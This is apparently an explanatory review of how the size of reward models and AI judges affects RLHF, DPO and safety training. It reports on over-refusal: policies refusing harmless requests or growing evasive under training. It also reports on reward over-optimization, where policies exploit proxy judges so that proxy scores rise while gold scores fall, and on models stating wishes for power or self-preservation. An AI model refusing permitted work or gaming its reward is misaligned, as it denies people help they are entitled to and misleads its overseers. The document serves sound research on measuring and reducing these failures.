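Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without printing the values, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Both reward models have $\alpha = 0.6$, and the larger one has a lower $\gamma$.

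| Method | Reward model | $\gamma$ | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | Smaller | 0.15 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-$n$ | Larger | 0.10 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | Smaller | 0.30 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | Larger | 0.24 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.08 |

With best-of-$n$ sampling, the larger reward model's peak is about 50% higher than the smaller model's, but reaching it takes about 22,000 answers per prompt, compared with about 150 for the smaller model. A developer who samples only a few answers would get little of the benefit.

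The advantage of the larger reward model therefore depends on how far the policy moves. At a distance of 1, the best-of-$n$ scores are 0.45 with the smaller model and 0.50 with the larger. They are 0.60 and 0.80 at a distance of 2, and 0.45 and 0.90 at a distance of 3. With equal $\alpha$, the gap is the difference between the two values of $\gamma$ multiplied by $d^2$, or by $d \log d$ in reinforcement learning. With the same two reward models, an experiment can find almost no effect of size under light optimization and a large effect under heavy optimization.

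Fresh labels would reduce the gap. Suppose developers divide the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d + \gamma \log k)$$

The added term $\gamma d \log k$ is larger for a smaller reward model because its $\gamma$ is higher. In the example, at a distance of 4.5, the larger model's lead falls from 0.41 with one round to 0.22 with two. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail for very short rounds, where the underlying curve is wrong.

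### More labels and a larger policy

The amount of label data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged across sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same data gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the models needed new examples, not just more training.

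Above that threshold, more labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need fewer labels to reach the threshold, but the researchers say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of the setup. The coefficients also varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

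The researchers suspected that any two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how many labels they were trained on. They found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could make up for a smaller reward model by training it on more labels, at least until more labels stop improving it.

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The pattern held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how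 alignment problems change with model size, describes the dependence on policy size as weak but notes that the evidence comes from only two sizes.

### What a single gold standard leaves out

The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, and most were far smaller than any reward model a developer would choose now. The trend may continue at larger sizes, but the study did not test them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability because it leaves out how much text a model was trained on. A 3-billion-parameter proxy from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to one of the same size today.

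The gold standard was also a model and could make mistakes. When the small proxy chose among 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. People would presumably prefer the sponge, but the change appears as an improvement in the curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that real results could differ because reward models tend to resemble one another.

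The study's main limitation for choosing a labeler is that all the labels came from the gold model and agreed perfectly with that model's scores. The study varied the size of the reward model, which learns from labels. A smaller judge that produces the labels might cause different problems. If a labeler consistently favored long answers, a larger reward model might learn that bias more faithfully. The gold score would not reveal the problem if the gold model had the same bias.

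### DPO and the models of 2026

DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of the gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

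Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none under IPO. Smaller models also relied more on response length, a simple feature that is easy to learn from the labels. Among models of the same size, however, the accuracy of the implicit reward did not predict the win rate.

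OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data do not clearly favor either one. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the judge's size from that of the policy's size, because in DPO one network is both judge and policy. That may be why size mattered in this experiment, while policy size had little effect in OpenAI's study.

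*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the OpenAI design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 labels to train Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At every proxy size, the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Each fivefold increase in labels therefore adds slightly less than the one before. The pattern also held when the labels were noisy enough that a third of them were reversed.

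These fits test the shape of the growth at each size, not how much higher the peak is for a larger proxy. The paper also proves an upper limit on the gain from a given number of labels that does not depend on the reward model's size. But the proof assumes that only the labels carry information about which answers are good. A large pretrained model already has some of that information, which may be what makes it a better judge.

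The most direct recent test of size is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Each judge then compared pairs of short stories that the policy wrote during DPO training. The researchers rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

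When a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained with judges that gave only a verdict, its rating was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. Ratings therefore kept rising even when the judge was larger than the policy. The researchers' fit across all the runs gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size, though the gain from 4 to 14 billion here is only about 90 points per doubling. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, 1488 to 1437.

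Over-optimization also persisted in a separate comparison with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Late in training, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

The size effect therefore held with current models, but the evidence has the same weakness as OpenAI's. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and came from the same model family as the judges and policies. Each configuration also had only one training run. Among the best stories from a 4-billion-parameter policy and a verdict-only judge of the same size, 94% began with the same line. The gold model still rated them highly, so part of the benefit of a larger judge may come from matching the gold model's preferences more closely, whether or not readers share them.

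## Judge size in harmlessness labelling: Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's safety rules

A chatbot can mishandle a sensitive request by answering when it should refuse, or by refusing when the request is harmless. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, several prominent models of 2023 refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a Linux process, because of a single word. This over-refusal has since become less common. A judge that labels answers for harmlessness has to recognize needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, and a small judge may be better at one than the other.

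Google's study doesn't show how judge size affects the harmlessness of trained models, because it used only its largest judge to label dialogues and counted refusals as harmless in its 88% harmless rate. Studies from Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to an answer. Between them, they varied the size of the labeller, the reward model, and a model that scores the policy's answers during training.

### Labelling by a written principle

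Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on the HH-RLHF data, often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harm. Instead, they had a language model apply a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

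The method begins with supervised training. A helpful assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask the assistant to criticize its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, and use the result as the starting policy.

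In the next stage, the starting policy writes two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts. The judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, receives the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples come before the question. The judge's probabilities for the two options become the label, as in Google's later method. The researchers found that drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout.

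In this basic version, the judge is a pretrained model without any instruction training. The reward model is trained on the judge's unrounded probabilities, which worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1. The researchers think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when the judge gave an answer a 70% chance of being the better one, it was better about 70% of the time.

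Anthropic also tried prompting the judge to reason step by step before choosing. The judge was an assistant trained to be helpful, which wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. Its reasoning usually ended by naming the preferred option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflected its uncertainty. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

The researchers' remedy was to limit every probability to the range from 40% to 60%. The soft-label loss described earlier shows what this does. For a pair with label $p$, the loss is smallest when the preferred answer leads by

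$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 0.99 therefore trains the reward model towards scoring the preferred response 4.6 points higher. Limiting labels to 80% reduces this gap to 1.4 points, and limiting them to 60% reduces it to 0.4. The researchers tried both limits, and 60% worked better. At that limit, nearly every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6. A larger judge can then help only by choosing correctly more often, because the labels no longer reflect its better estimates of which pairs are close.

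### Accuracy as Anthropic's labeler grows

The researchers tested how well models of different sizes could judge, using 438 pairs of answers that they had written and ranked themselves. About half came from an older set on which the best models already scored well over 90%. They wrote the other 217 to be harder. These mostly involved subtle questions of harm, and in some the better answer was harmless and useful while the worse one was evasive.

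Accuracy rose clearly with model size. Step-by-step reasoning raised it further, mainly for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted judges were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels, and the researchers expected still larger judges to match the reward models. The paper shows these results in a graph without printing the values.

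The 438 pairs mix helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the rising curve does not separate a judge's ability to spot harm from its ability to recognize an evasive answer. The researchers also tested whether models could tell harmful from ethical behaviour in 254 conversations and correctly sort 287 harmful ones into nine categories. They concluded that identifying harm would become easier as models improved.

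The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons mixed with the AI harmlessness labels. They aimed to make an already helpful assistant harmless without human harmlessness labels. They expected that AI could supply the helpfulness labels too, but left that to later work.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. The new policies were almost never evasive. But these crowdworkers had been told that, when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The people who supplied the older human labels had not. The result therefore partly reflects a change in Anthropic's instructions, and a human labeler given the new instructions might have done as well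 as the AI judge. When reinforcement learning ran too long, over-optimization made the policies harsh or led them to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Bai and colleagues' curve shows that larger judges choose the better answer more often. They trained policies of several sizes but did not train the same policy on labels from judges of different sizes, so the curve can't show how much of that advantage would carry over to a policy trained on the labels. In Google's experiment, very little did.

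### A general principle and the size of the reward model

Some undesirable behaviour is harder to recognize than an insult or instructions for a crime. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied statements in which a model claims to want power, self-preservation or copies of itself, shows a taste for risk, or insists on its own identity. They wrote four principles for each of these traits, and a general constitution of nine principles that are all variations on choosing whatever is best for humanity.

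The labeler in these experiments was always a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers varied the size of the reward model trained on its labels, using 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. They tested each reward model on nine sets of questions, where each question had a harmless answer and a risky one, and counted how often the harmless answer scored higher.

With the specific principles, reward models of up to 52 billion parameters handled the simpler traits, especially a stated desire for survival, but did badly on most others. The 175-billion-parameter model did far better. With the general constitution, the improvement was even sharper, and the principles seemed to work only at the largest size. The researchers tested no models between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so the improvement could be more gradual than it looks.

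Even the smaller reward models trained on the general constitution did rather well at detecting ordinary harm, as measured on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. The largest model trained on that constitution beat a reward model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Requiring four people to agree probably left mainly clear cases, which would make the small models look better than they are. But the same small models, trained on the same labels, could detect ordinary harm and not a wish for power, so the capability a judge needs depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

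Larger models did not always do better, either. Among the reward models trained on the specific principles, the larger ones became less accurate on ordinary harm as they learned to recognize the five traits. They may have learned the labels' narrow criteria more thoroughly.

The model that wrote the answers also affected the results. Kundu and colleagues generated pairs of answers with assistants of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters and had the same judge label them all. The smallest assistant's answers produced the best reward models. With the largest assistant's answers, reward models of every size were mediocre and the jump at 175 billion parameters disappeared. The researchers suggest that the small assistant's answers were more varied, so the pairs contained clearer contrasts. An experiment on judge size could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on which model wrote the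 answers.

The researchers then trained policies, all with 175 billion parameters. A policy rewarded only for doing what was best for humanity became evasive after about 250 training steps. Adding an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons to the reward model's training data prevented this, and the resulting policy was almost as harmless as one trained on explicit principles about harm.

The two measures of harmlessness disagreed about the evasive policy. Crowdworkers, who were told to penalize evasion, rated it worse as training went on. Its score on an automatic 0-to-4 scale of harm in each conversation, which did not penalize evasion, was the least harmful of all. With only the automatic score, the policy's growing evasiveness would have looked like progress.

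### Short yes-or-no questions in place of a principle

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what harm is. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gave the judge much less discretion. Its policy sorts requests into three groups. Some call for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Requests about self-harm call for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The rest call for a full answer, including those that only mention a dangerous subject, such as a question about crime statistics or a request to classify a hateful text.

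The researchers broke these policies down into 21 true-or-false propositions about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, criticizes the user, or contains disallowed content. A language model called the grader checks each proposition separately. Its prompt contains instructions and examples and asks for "yes" or "no", and the researchers use the probability of "yes" as the proposition's score. They had noticed that models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating an answer against a long policy. They also use these scores to compute the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed.

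The grader's numbers then have to become a reward. For a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on human helpfulness labels, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's numbers and $w_i$ is its weight. There are between 18 and 23 such numbers, depending on which kind of response the request calls for.

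To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. The written rules put the four in order. The weights then minimize the average, over all pairs in which answer $a$ ranks above answer $b$, of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

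This is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

An example with invented numbers shows how the grader's quality affects the reward. One prompt in the study asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a real answer 1.0 and a refusal 0.8, and the only other term is the grader's probability that the text is a refusal, with a weight of −2. A good grader gives the real answer 0.02 and the refusal 0.98, so the totals are 0.96 and −1.16 and the real answer leads by 2.12. A poor grader gives them 0.45 and 0.55, so the totals are 0.1 and −0.3 and the lead is only 0.4.

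Fitting could correct this by changing the weight to −8, which would raise the lead to one point. But the same weight applies to every harmless request, so if the grader scored the answers to another prompt in the wrong order, that error would now count four times as much. Changing the weight would not help if the grader gave both answers 0.5.

The grader scores each answer to a safety-related prompt during reinforcement learning, which is a form of online judging. The only human labels the safety rules needed were the researchers' own judgments of 518 example answers, which they used to refine the grader's prompts.

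### What changed with the size of OpenAI's grader

The study compared four graders. OpenAI does not give their parameter counts. It says the Large model is comparable in size to GPT-4, and describes the others by how much computation was used to train them.

| Grader | Training compute relative to Large | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
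|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Accuracy is averaged over the 21 propositions on the 518 hand-labelled answers. A ranking error occurs when the fitted reward ranks a flawed answer above the ideal one.

XSmall's results make the other graders' high accuracy on harm look much less impressive as evidence that a small grader can spot it. On the proposition about disallowed content, Small scored 92.5%, Medium 92.9% and Large 96.9%, compared with only 61.8%, 64.6% and 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied with the request. But XSmall scored 7.4% on disallowed content, and its score and Small's add up to almost exactly 100%. Their scores also add up to about 100% on most of the other propositions, such as the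 one on threatening language, where XSmall scored 2.9% and Small 97.6%.

Two graders would produce this pattern if one answered "yes" to nearly everything and the other "no". Small's 92.5% may therefore mean only that about 92.5% of the examples contained no disallowed content. If so, only Large's yes-or-no answers identify harm much better than always giving the same answer would.

Yet the reward built on Small's output made few errors where the right response was a hard refusal. The reward uses the grader's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers. A grader whose most likely answer is always "no" may still assign a slightly higher probability of "yes" to a bomb recipe than to an apology, and the fitted weights can enlarge that difference. Hard refusals are also formulaic, so they are probably easy to recognize.

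Small graders did much worse on harmless requests than on hard refusals. On harmless requests, XSmall's reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in a third of comparisons, and Small's did so in a sixth. Large's error rate was roughly a twentieth of XSmall's for both types of prompt, a drop of about 5 percentage points for hard refusals and 31 for harmless requests. A Large model wrote the example answers, and the researchers used their own rules, among other filters, to confirm that each one had the intended traits. This may give the Large grader some advantage.

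Mu and colleagues then trained a Medium-sized policy with each grader and kept everything else the same, including a Large reward model for helpfulness. Anthropic's studies did not include this experiment. Mu and colleagues report, in a graph and in words, that the share of answers without disallowed content stayed about constant as the grader grew, while needless refusals became less frequent.

The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with those in between and good again with the largest. The researchers' explanation is that a small grader mainly encourages refusal, so the policy learns to refuse often and well. A somewhat better grader teaches the policy to refuse less but not to refuse in good style, and only the largest teaches both.

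The error rates in the table fit this explanation. Even XSmall's reward usually favours a proper refusal of a dangerous request, but it often fails to penalize a refusal of a harmless one. A policy trained on it can therefore gain a lot of reward by refusing, with little risk of losing any.

Constant safety across grader sizes is therefore weak evidence that a tiny grader can recognize harm, because a policy that refuses too much is safe even if its grader cannot recognize harm. Every policy had also learned from the same ideal answers during supervised fine-tuning. In the standard setup, about 90% of the Medium policy's answers were already free of disallowed content before reinforcement learning, and training with the Large grader raised this only to about 94%. That left little room for the grader's size to show an effect on safety.

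The evaluation may also favor policies trained with the Large grader, because the researchers measured all the policies with that grader and the same propositions, and those policies may have learned to exploit its errors. The evaluation did use different prompts, and simple yes-or-no thresholds instead of the fitted weights. People checked the results only for policies trained with the Large grader, so no human evaluation confirms the trend across grader sizes.

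### Over-refusal caused by the data

Needless refusals also have causes other than a small grader. Mu and colleagues trained another model on safety labels from experienced annotators who knew the company's policies well. The researchers rated answers from the three main models themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Source of safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
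|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rules checked by the Large grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two percentages, so a policy must do well on both to score highly. The policy trained on human labels never gave a disallowed answer, but it refused about one harmless request in seven, including the question about stealing a base. The rule-based policy was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests.

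The human-labelled policy in the table was a second attempt, because the first refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The problem was the mix of answers the annotators were given, not their ratings. They rated four answers per prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the four. Refusals therefore appeared in the reward model's training data as good answers three times as often as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of that data, but the imbalance was enough to make the policy over-refuse. The researchers corrected it by replacing one answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal.

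A larger judge would not have prevented this failure, because even correct labels on every pair would have left the same gap. Scoring during training closes the gap, because the grader can lower the reward for each needless refusal as soon as the policy writes it. When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, the share of harmless requests that a Medium policy refused fell from about 25% to 8%.

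This makes it harder to interpret any study in which a smaller judge produces an over-cautious policy. The judge may have failed to recognize needless refusals, or the pairs may have contained too few of them for any judge's labels to teach the policy to avoid them.

### Clear harm and needless refusals

OpenAI's experiment suggests that a judge's size matters more for avoiding needless refusals than for avoiding dangerous answers. A plausible reason is that a judge can recognise a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, without reading the request. A refusal looks the same after a dangerous request as after a harmless one, so to tell whether it was needless, the judge has to read the request and work out what the user wants.

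The evidence for a difference comes from one policy size and four graders, and it concerns a fairly simple kind of harm. Judges of any size are less reliable when harm is less obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models identify explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study had no reference answers and instead measured how consistently the judges agreed with themselves and with one another. Still, its result resembles that of Kundu and colleagues, whose smaller reward models could handle crude harm but missed most of the subtler traits.

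*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also found that the source of the labels affected over-refusal more than safety. It labelled the same 443 pairs with a judge model and with a rule-based method, and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policy trained on the rule-based labels refused harmless prompts 5.1 percentage points less often. Refusals of toxic prompts differed by only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

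The study did not vary the judge's size, and the rule-based method had already selected the pairs it used, so its results don't show which of the two kinds of labels is better in general. The policy that refused less also reached the answer length limit more often, in 71% of its answers to harmless prompts compared with 66% for the other policy, so some requests it accepted did not get a complete answer.

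Small models have trouble with other parts of Anthropic's method as well. Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique before revising an answer made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3-8B, a model about a sixth the size of Anthropic's main one. The success rate of harmful prompts fell by 40.8%, but the model became less helpful and showed clear signs of collapse, a breakdown in output quality. Zhang attributes this to the poor quality of what small models write for their own training. Since the procedure uses both self-written answers and preference labels, the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the labels.

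Refusal style, which was worse with OpenAI's middle-sized graders, is also difficult for small models that revise their own answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), several such models criticized and rewrote their responses to harmful prompts, under instructions to refuse politely and give a reason. Only R1-Llama, a small model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, consistently turned blunt rejections into refusals that gave a reason.

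## A 125-million-parameter judge against human labels and GPT-4

Small models struggle to write criticism or well-phrased refusals. A judge trained on human labels has an easier task because it only has to score existing answers. Tao and Li used OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2022, as such a judge. Policies trained on its labels scored as well as policies trained on human labels, or slightly better. The study is the main source of the claim that very small judges can rival people, and Tao and Li conclude that a judge's size has little effect on the final policy.

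### From human labels to a judge to a policy

The researchers removed long examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, which left about 100,000 training pairs. They split these at random into two halves, then trained OPT-125M on the human labels of the first half and had it label the second half by its implicit reward, as described earlier.

That reward is $\beta$ times the change DPO makes in an answer's log-probability. Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of a long answer from −60 to −55 and lowers that of a short one from −20 to −22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the study, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the judge picks the long answer even though the model gives it a far lower probability both before and after DPO. The label records only which answer won, so the policy gets no information about how close the two rewards were.

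In the last step, the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on the answers the judge preferred, then trained it with DPO on the judge's labels. For comparison, they trained a policy of the same size on the same pairs with the original human labels. A gold reward model scored the policies' answers to test prompts.

| Task | Policy | Gold reward, human labels | Gold reward, OPT-125M labels |
|---|---|---|---|
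| Dialogue | OPT-1.3B | 4.63 | 4.84 |
| Dialogue | OPT-2.7B | 5.39 | 5.59 |
| Dialogue | OPT-6.7B | 6.19 | 6.65 |
| Dialogue | OPT-13B | 6.69 | 6.91 |
| Dialogue | Gemma-7B | 7.28 | 7.49 |
| Dialogue | Mistral-7B | 7.19 | 7.90 |
| Dialogue | Llama-2-7B | 8.20 | 8.52 |
| Reddit TL;DR | OPT-1.3B | 2.71 | 3.29 |
| Reddit TL;DR | OPT-2.7B | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| Reddit TL;DR | OPT-6.7B | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Reddit TL;DR | OPT-13B | 4.17 | 4.42 |

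The scores for the two tasks come from different gold models and can't be compared with each other. On the dialogue scale, the human-preferred answers in the dataset average 5.77 and the rejected ones 4.23. By comparison, the judge's labels have a small lead, mostly 0.2 to 0.5 points, while going from the smallest OPT policy to the largest adds about two points.

The researchers kept OPT-1.3B as the policy and varied the judge, labelling the pairs with four models. They trained three of them the same way on the same human labels. For the fourth, GPT-4, they used only a prompt, based on the one from Google's study.

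| Source of labels | Preparation for the task | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | – | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Trained on half of the human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Trained on half of the human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trained on half of the human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 4.52 |

Among the trained judges, the score rose by 0.07 with a 64-fold increase in parameters. GPT-4, the largest model in the table, scored lowest. Tao and Li take this as a sign that a small judge trained for the task can beat a far larger one that relies on its prompt. That is a fair reading of the scores, but we can learn little about the effect of size from this comparison, because the three small judges had seen about 50,000 choices by the crowdworkers whose labels they were predicting, and GPT-4 had seen none.

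### How much of the difference is chance

A difference of 0.07 or even 0.39 means little without knowing how far the scores move when one repeats the experiment. The researchers repeated the main comparison, with OPT-125M as judge and OPT-1.3B as policy, on five other random splits of the data. The average was 4.81 with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human labels, and they give the variances as 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then

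$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

The judge's lead of 0.14 is well within that. If the two figures are standard deviations, which people sometimes loosely call "variance", the standard error falls to about 0.08, and the lead is still below the usual threshold for significance.

If taken literally, a variance of 0.12 means that a single run typically lands about 0.35 from the average. The four judges' scores span 0.39, and the study reports one score for each. Because the judges labelled the same pairs, some of the variation between splits should cancel out, but the experiment could still have missed a sizeable effect of judge size. The experiment also used the smallest policy, trained with DPO for one pass through the data. OpenAI's scaling curves showed that light optimization can hide differences that appear when a policy moves further from its starting point.

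OPT-125M's labels came out ahead in all eleven comparisons in the first table. That would be strong evidence if the comparisons were independent. But the seven dialogue policies presumably all learned from one set of OPT-125M labels, and the four summarization policies from another, so a lucky split would help every policy that used it.

Other judges of similar size are a better test. The OPT-1.3B policy scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M, compared with 4.63 with human labels. The Mistral-7B policy scored 7.27 and 8.01 with the same two judges, compared with 7.19 with human labels. The choice among three tiny judges thus changed the Mistral policy's score by 0.74, roughly twice the spread among the four judges ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-4, although that spread was measured on a different policy.

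The researchers trained OPT-125M on different fractions of the dataset and had it label the rest. The number of human labels mattered more when there were very few.

| Share of human labels used to train the judge | Policy from the judge's labels | Policy from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

About 6,250 human labels were enough to train a judge that roughly matched people. The right-hand column also changes, because giving the judge a larger share of the pairs leaves fewer for the policy. When the judge's share was 1/16, the human-labelled policy learned from about 94,000 pairs and scored 4.37. When it was 1/2, the policy learned from 50,000 pairs and scored 4.63. More human labels should not normally make a policy worse. The lower score at 1/16 could come from the longer training, or be another sign that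 scores in this setup vary by a few tenths of a point for no important reason.

The judge's training method made no visible difference to the policy, which scored 4.86 with an ordinary reward model built from OPT-125M and 4.84 with the DPO version.

### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

OPT-125M chose the same answer as the crowdworkers in 60.6% of pairs. That is low for a judge meant to replace them, though Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample. The 60.6% figure may also not be robust. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports 52.1% for its own version of this judge, although it describes comparing the probabilities of the two answers directly, without dividing them by the SFT model's probabilities.

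To investigate how labels that contradict people in four pairs out of ten can produce an equally good policy, Tao and Li divided the judge's labels into those that matched the human ones and those that did not, and trained an OPT-1.3B policy on each group. They then built a control with the same error rate but random errors by reversing the human labels on a randomly chosen 39.4% of pairs. The table shows gains over the OPT-1.3B model before any fine-tuning, which scores about 2.2.

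| Training labels | Share matching human labels | Gold reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 | +2.61 |
| Only those that match | 100% | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Only those that contradict | 0% | 4.01 | +1.79 |
| Human labels with random reversals | 60.6% | 3.91 | +1.69 |
| Only the unreversed ones | 100% | 4.57 | +2.35 |
| Only the reversed ones | 0% | 1.53 | −0.69 |

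Removing the random errors raised the policy's score by 0.66, while removing the judge's disagreements with people had no effect. When every label contradicted the human one, a policy trained on the judge's contradictions scored 2.48 points higher than one trained on random contradictions, although the two sets differed only in which pairs they contained.

The gold model's scores for the answers in each group explain much of this. When the judge and the crowdworkers agreed, the preferred answer averaged 5.93 and the other 3.66, a gap of 2.27. When they disagreed, the judge's choice averaged 5.17 and the crowdworkers' choice 5.53, a gap of only 0.36. They mostly disagreed about pairs of decent answers, where a wrong label did little harm. Random reversals also affected pairs with one good and one bad answer, where a wrong label trains the policy to write the bad one.

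These figures allow a more direct comparison of the two sets of labels. The agreed pairs count equally for the judge and the crowdworkers, so any difference in label quality must come from the 39.4% of pairs on which they disagreed. On those pairs, the gold model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time and the human choice 55.7%. If the gold model is the standard, the human labels are more accurate by

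$$0.394 \times (0.557 - 0.443) \approx 0.045$$

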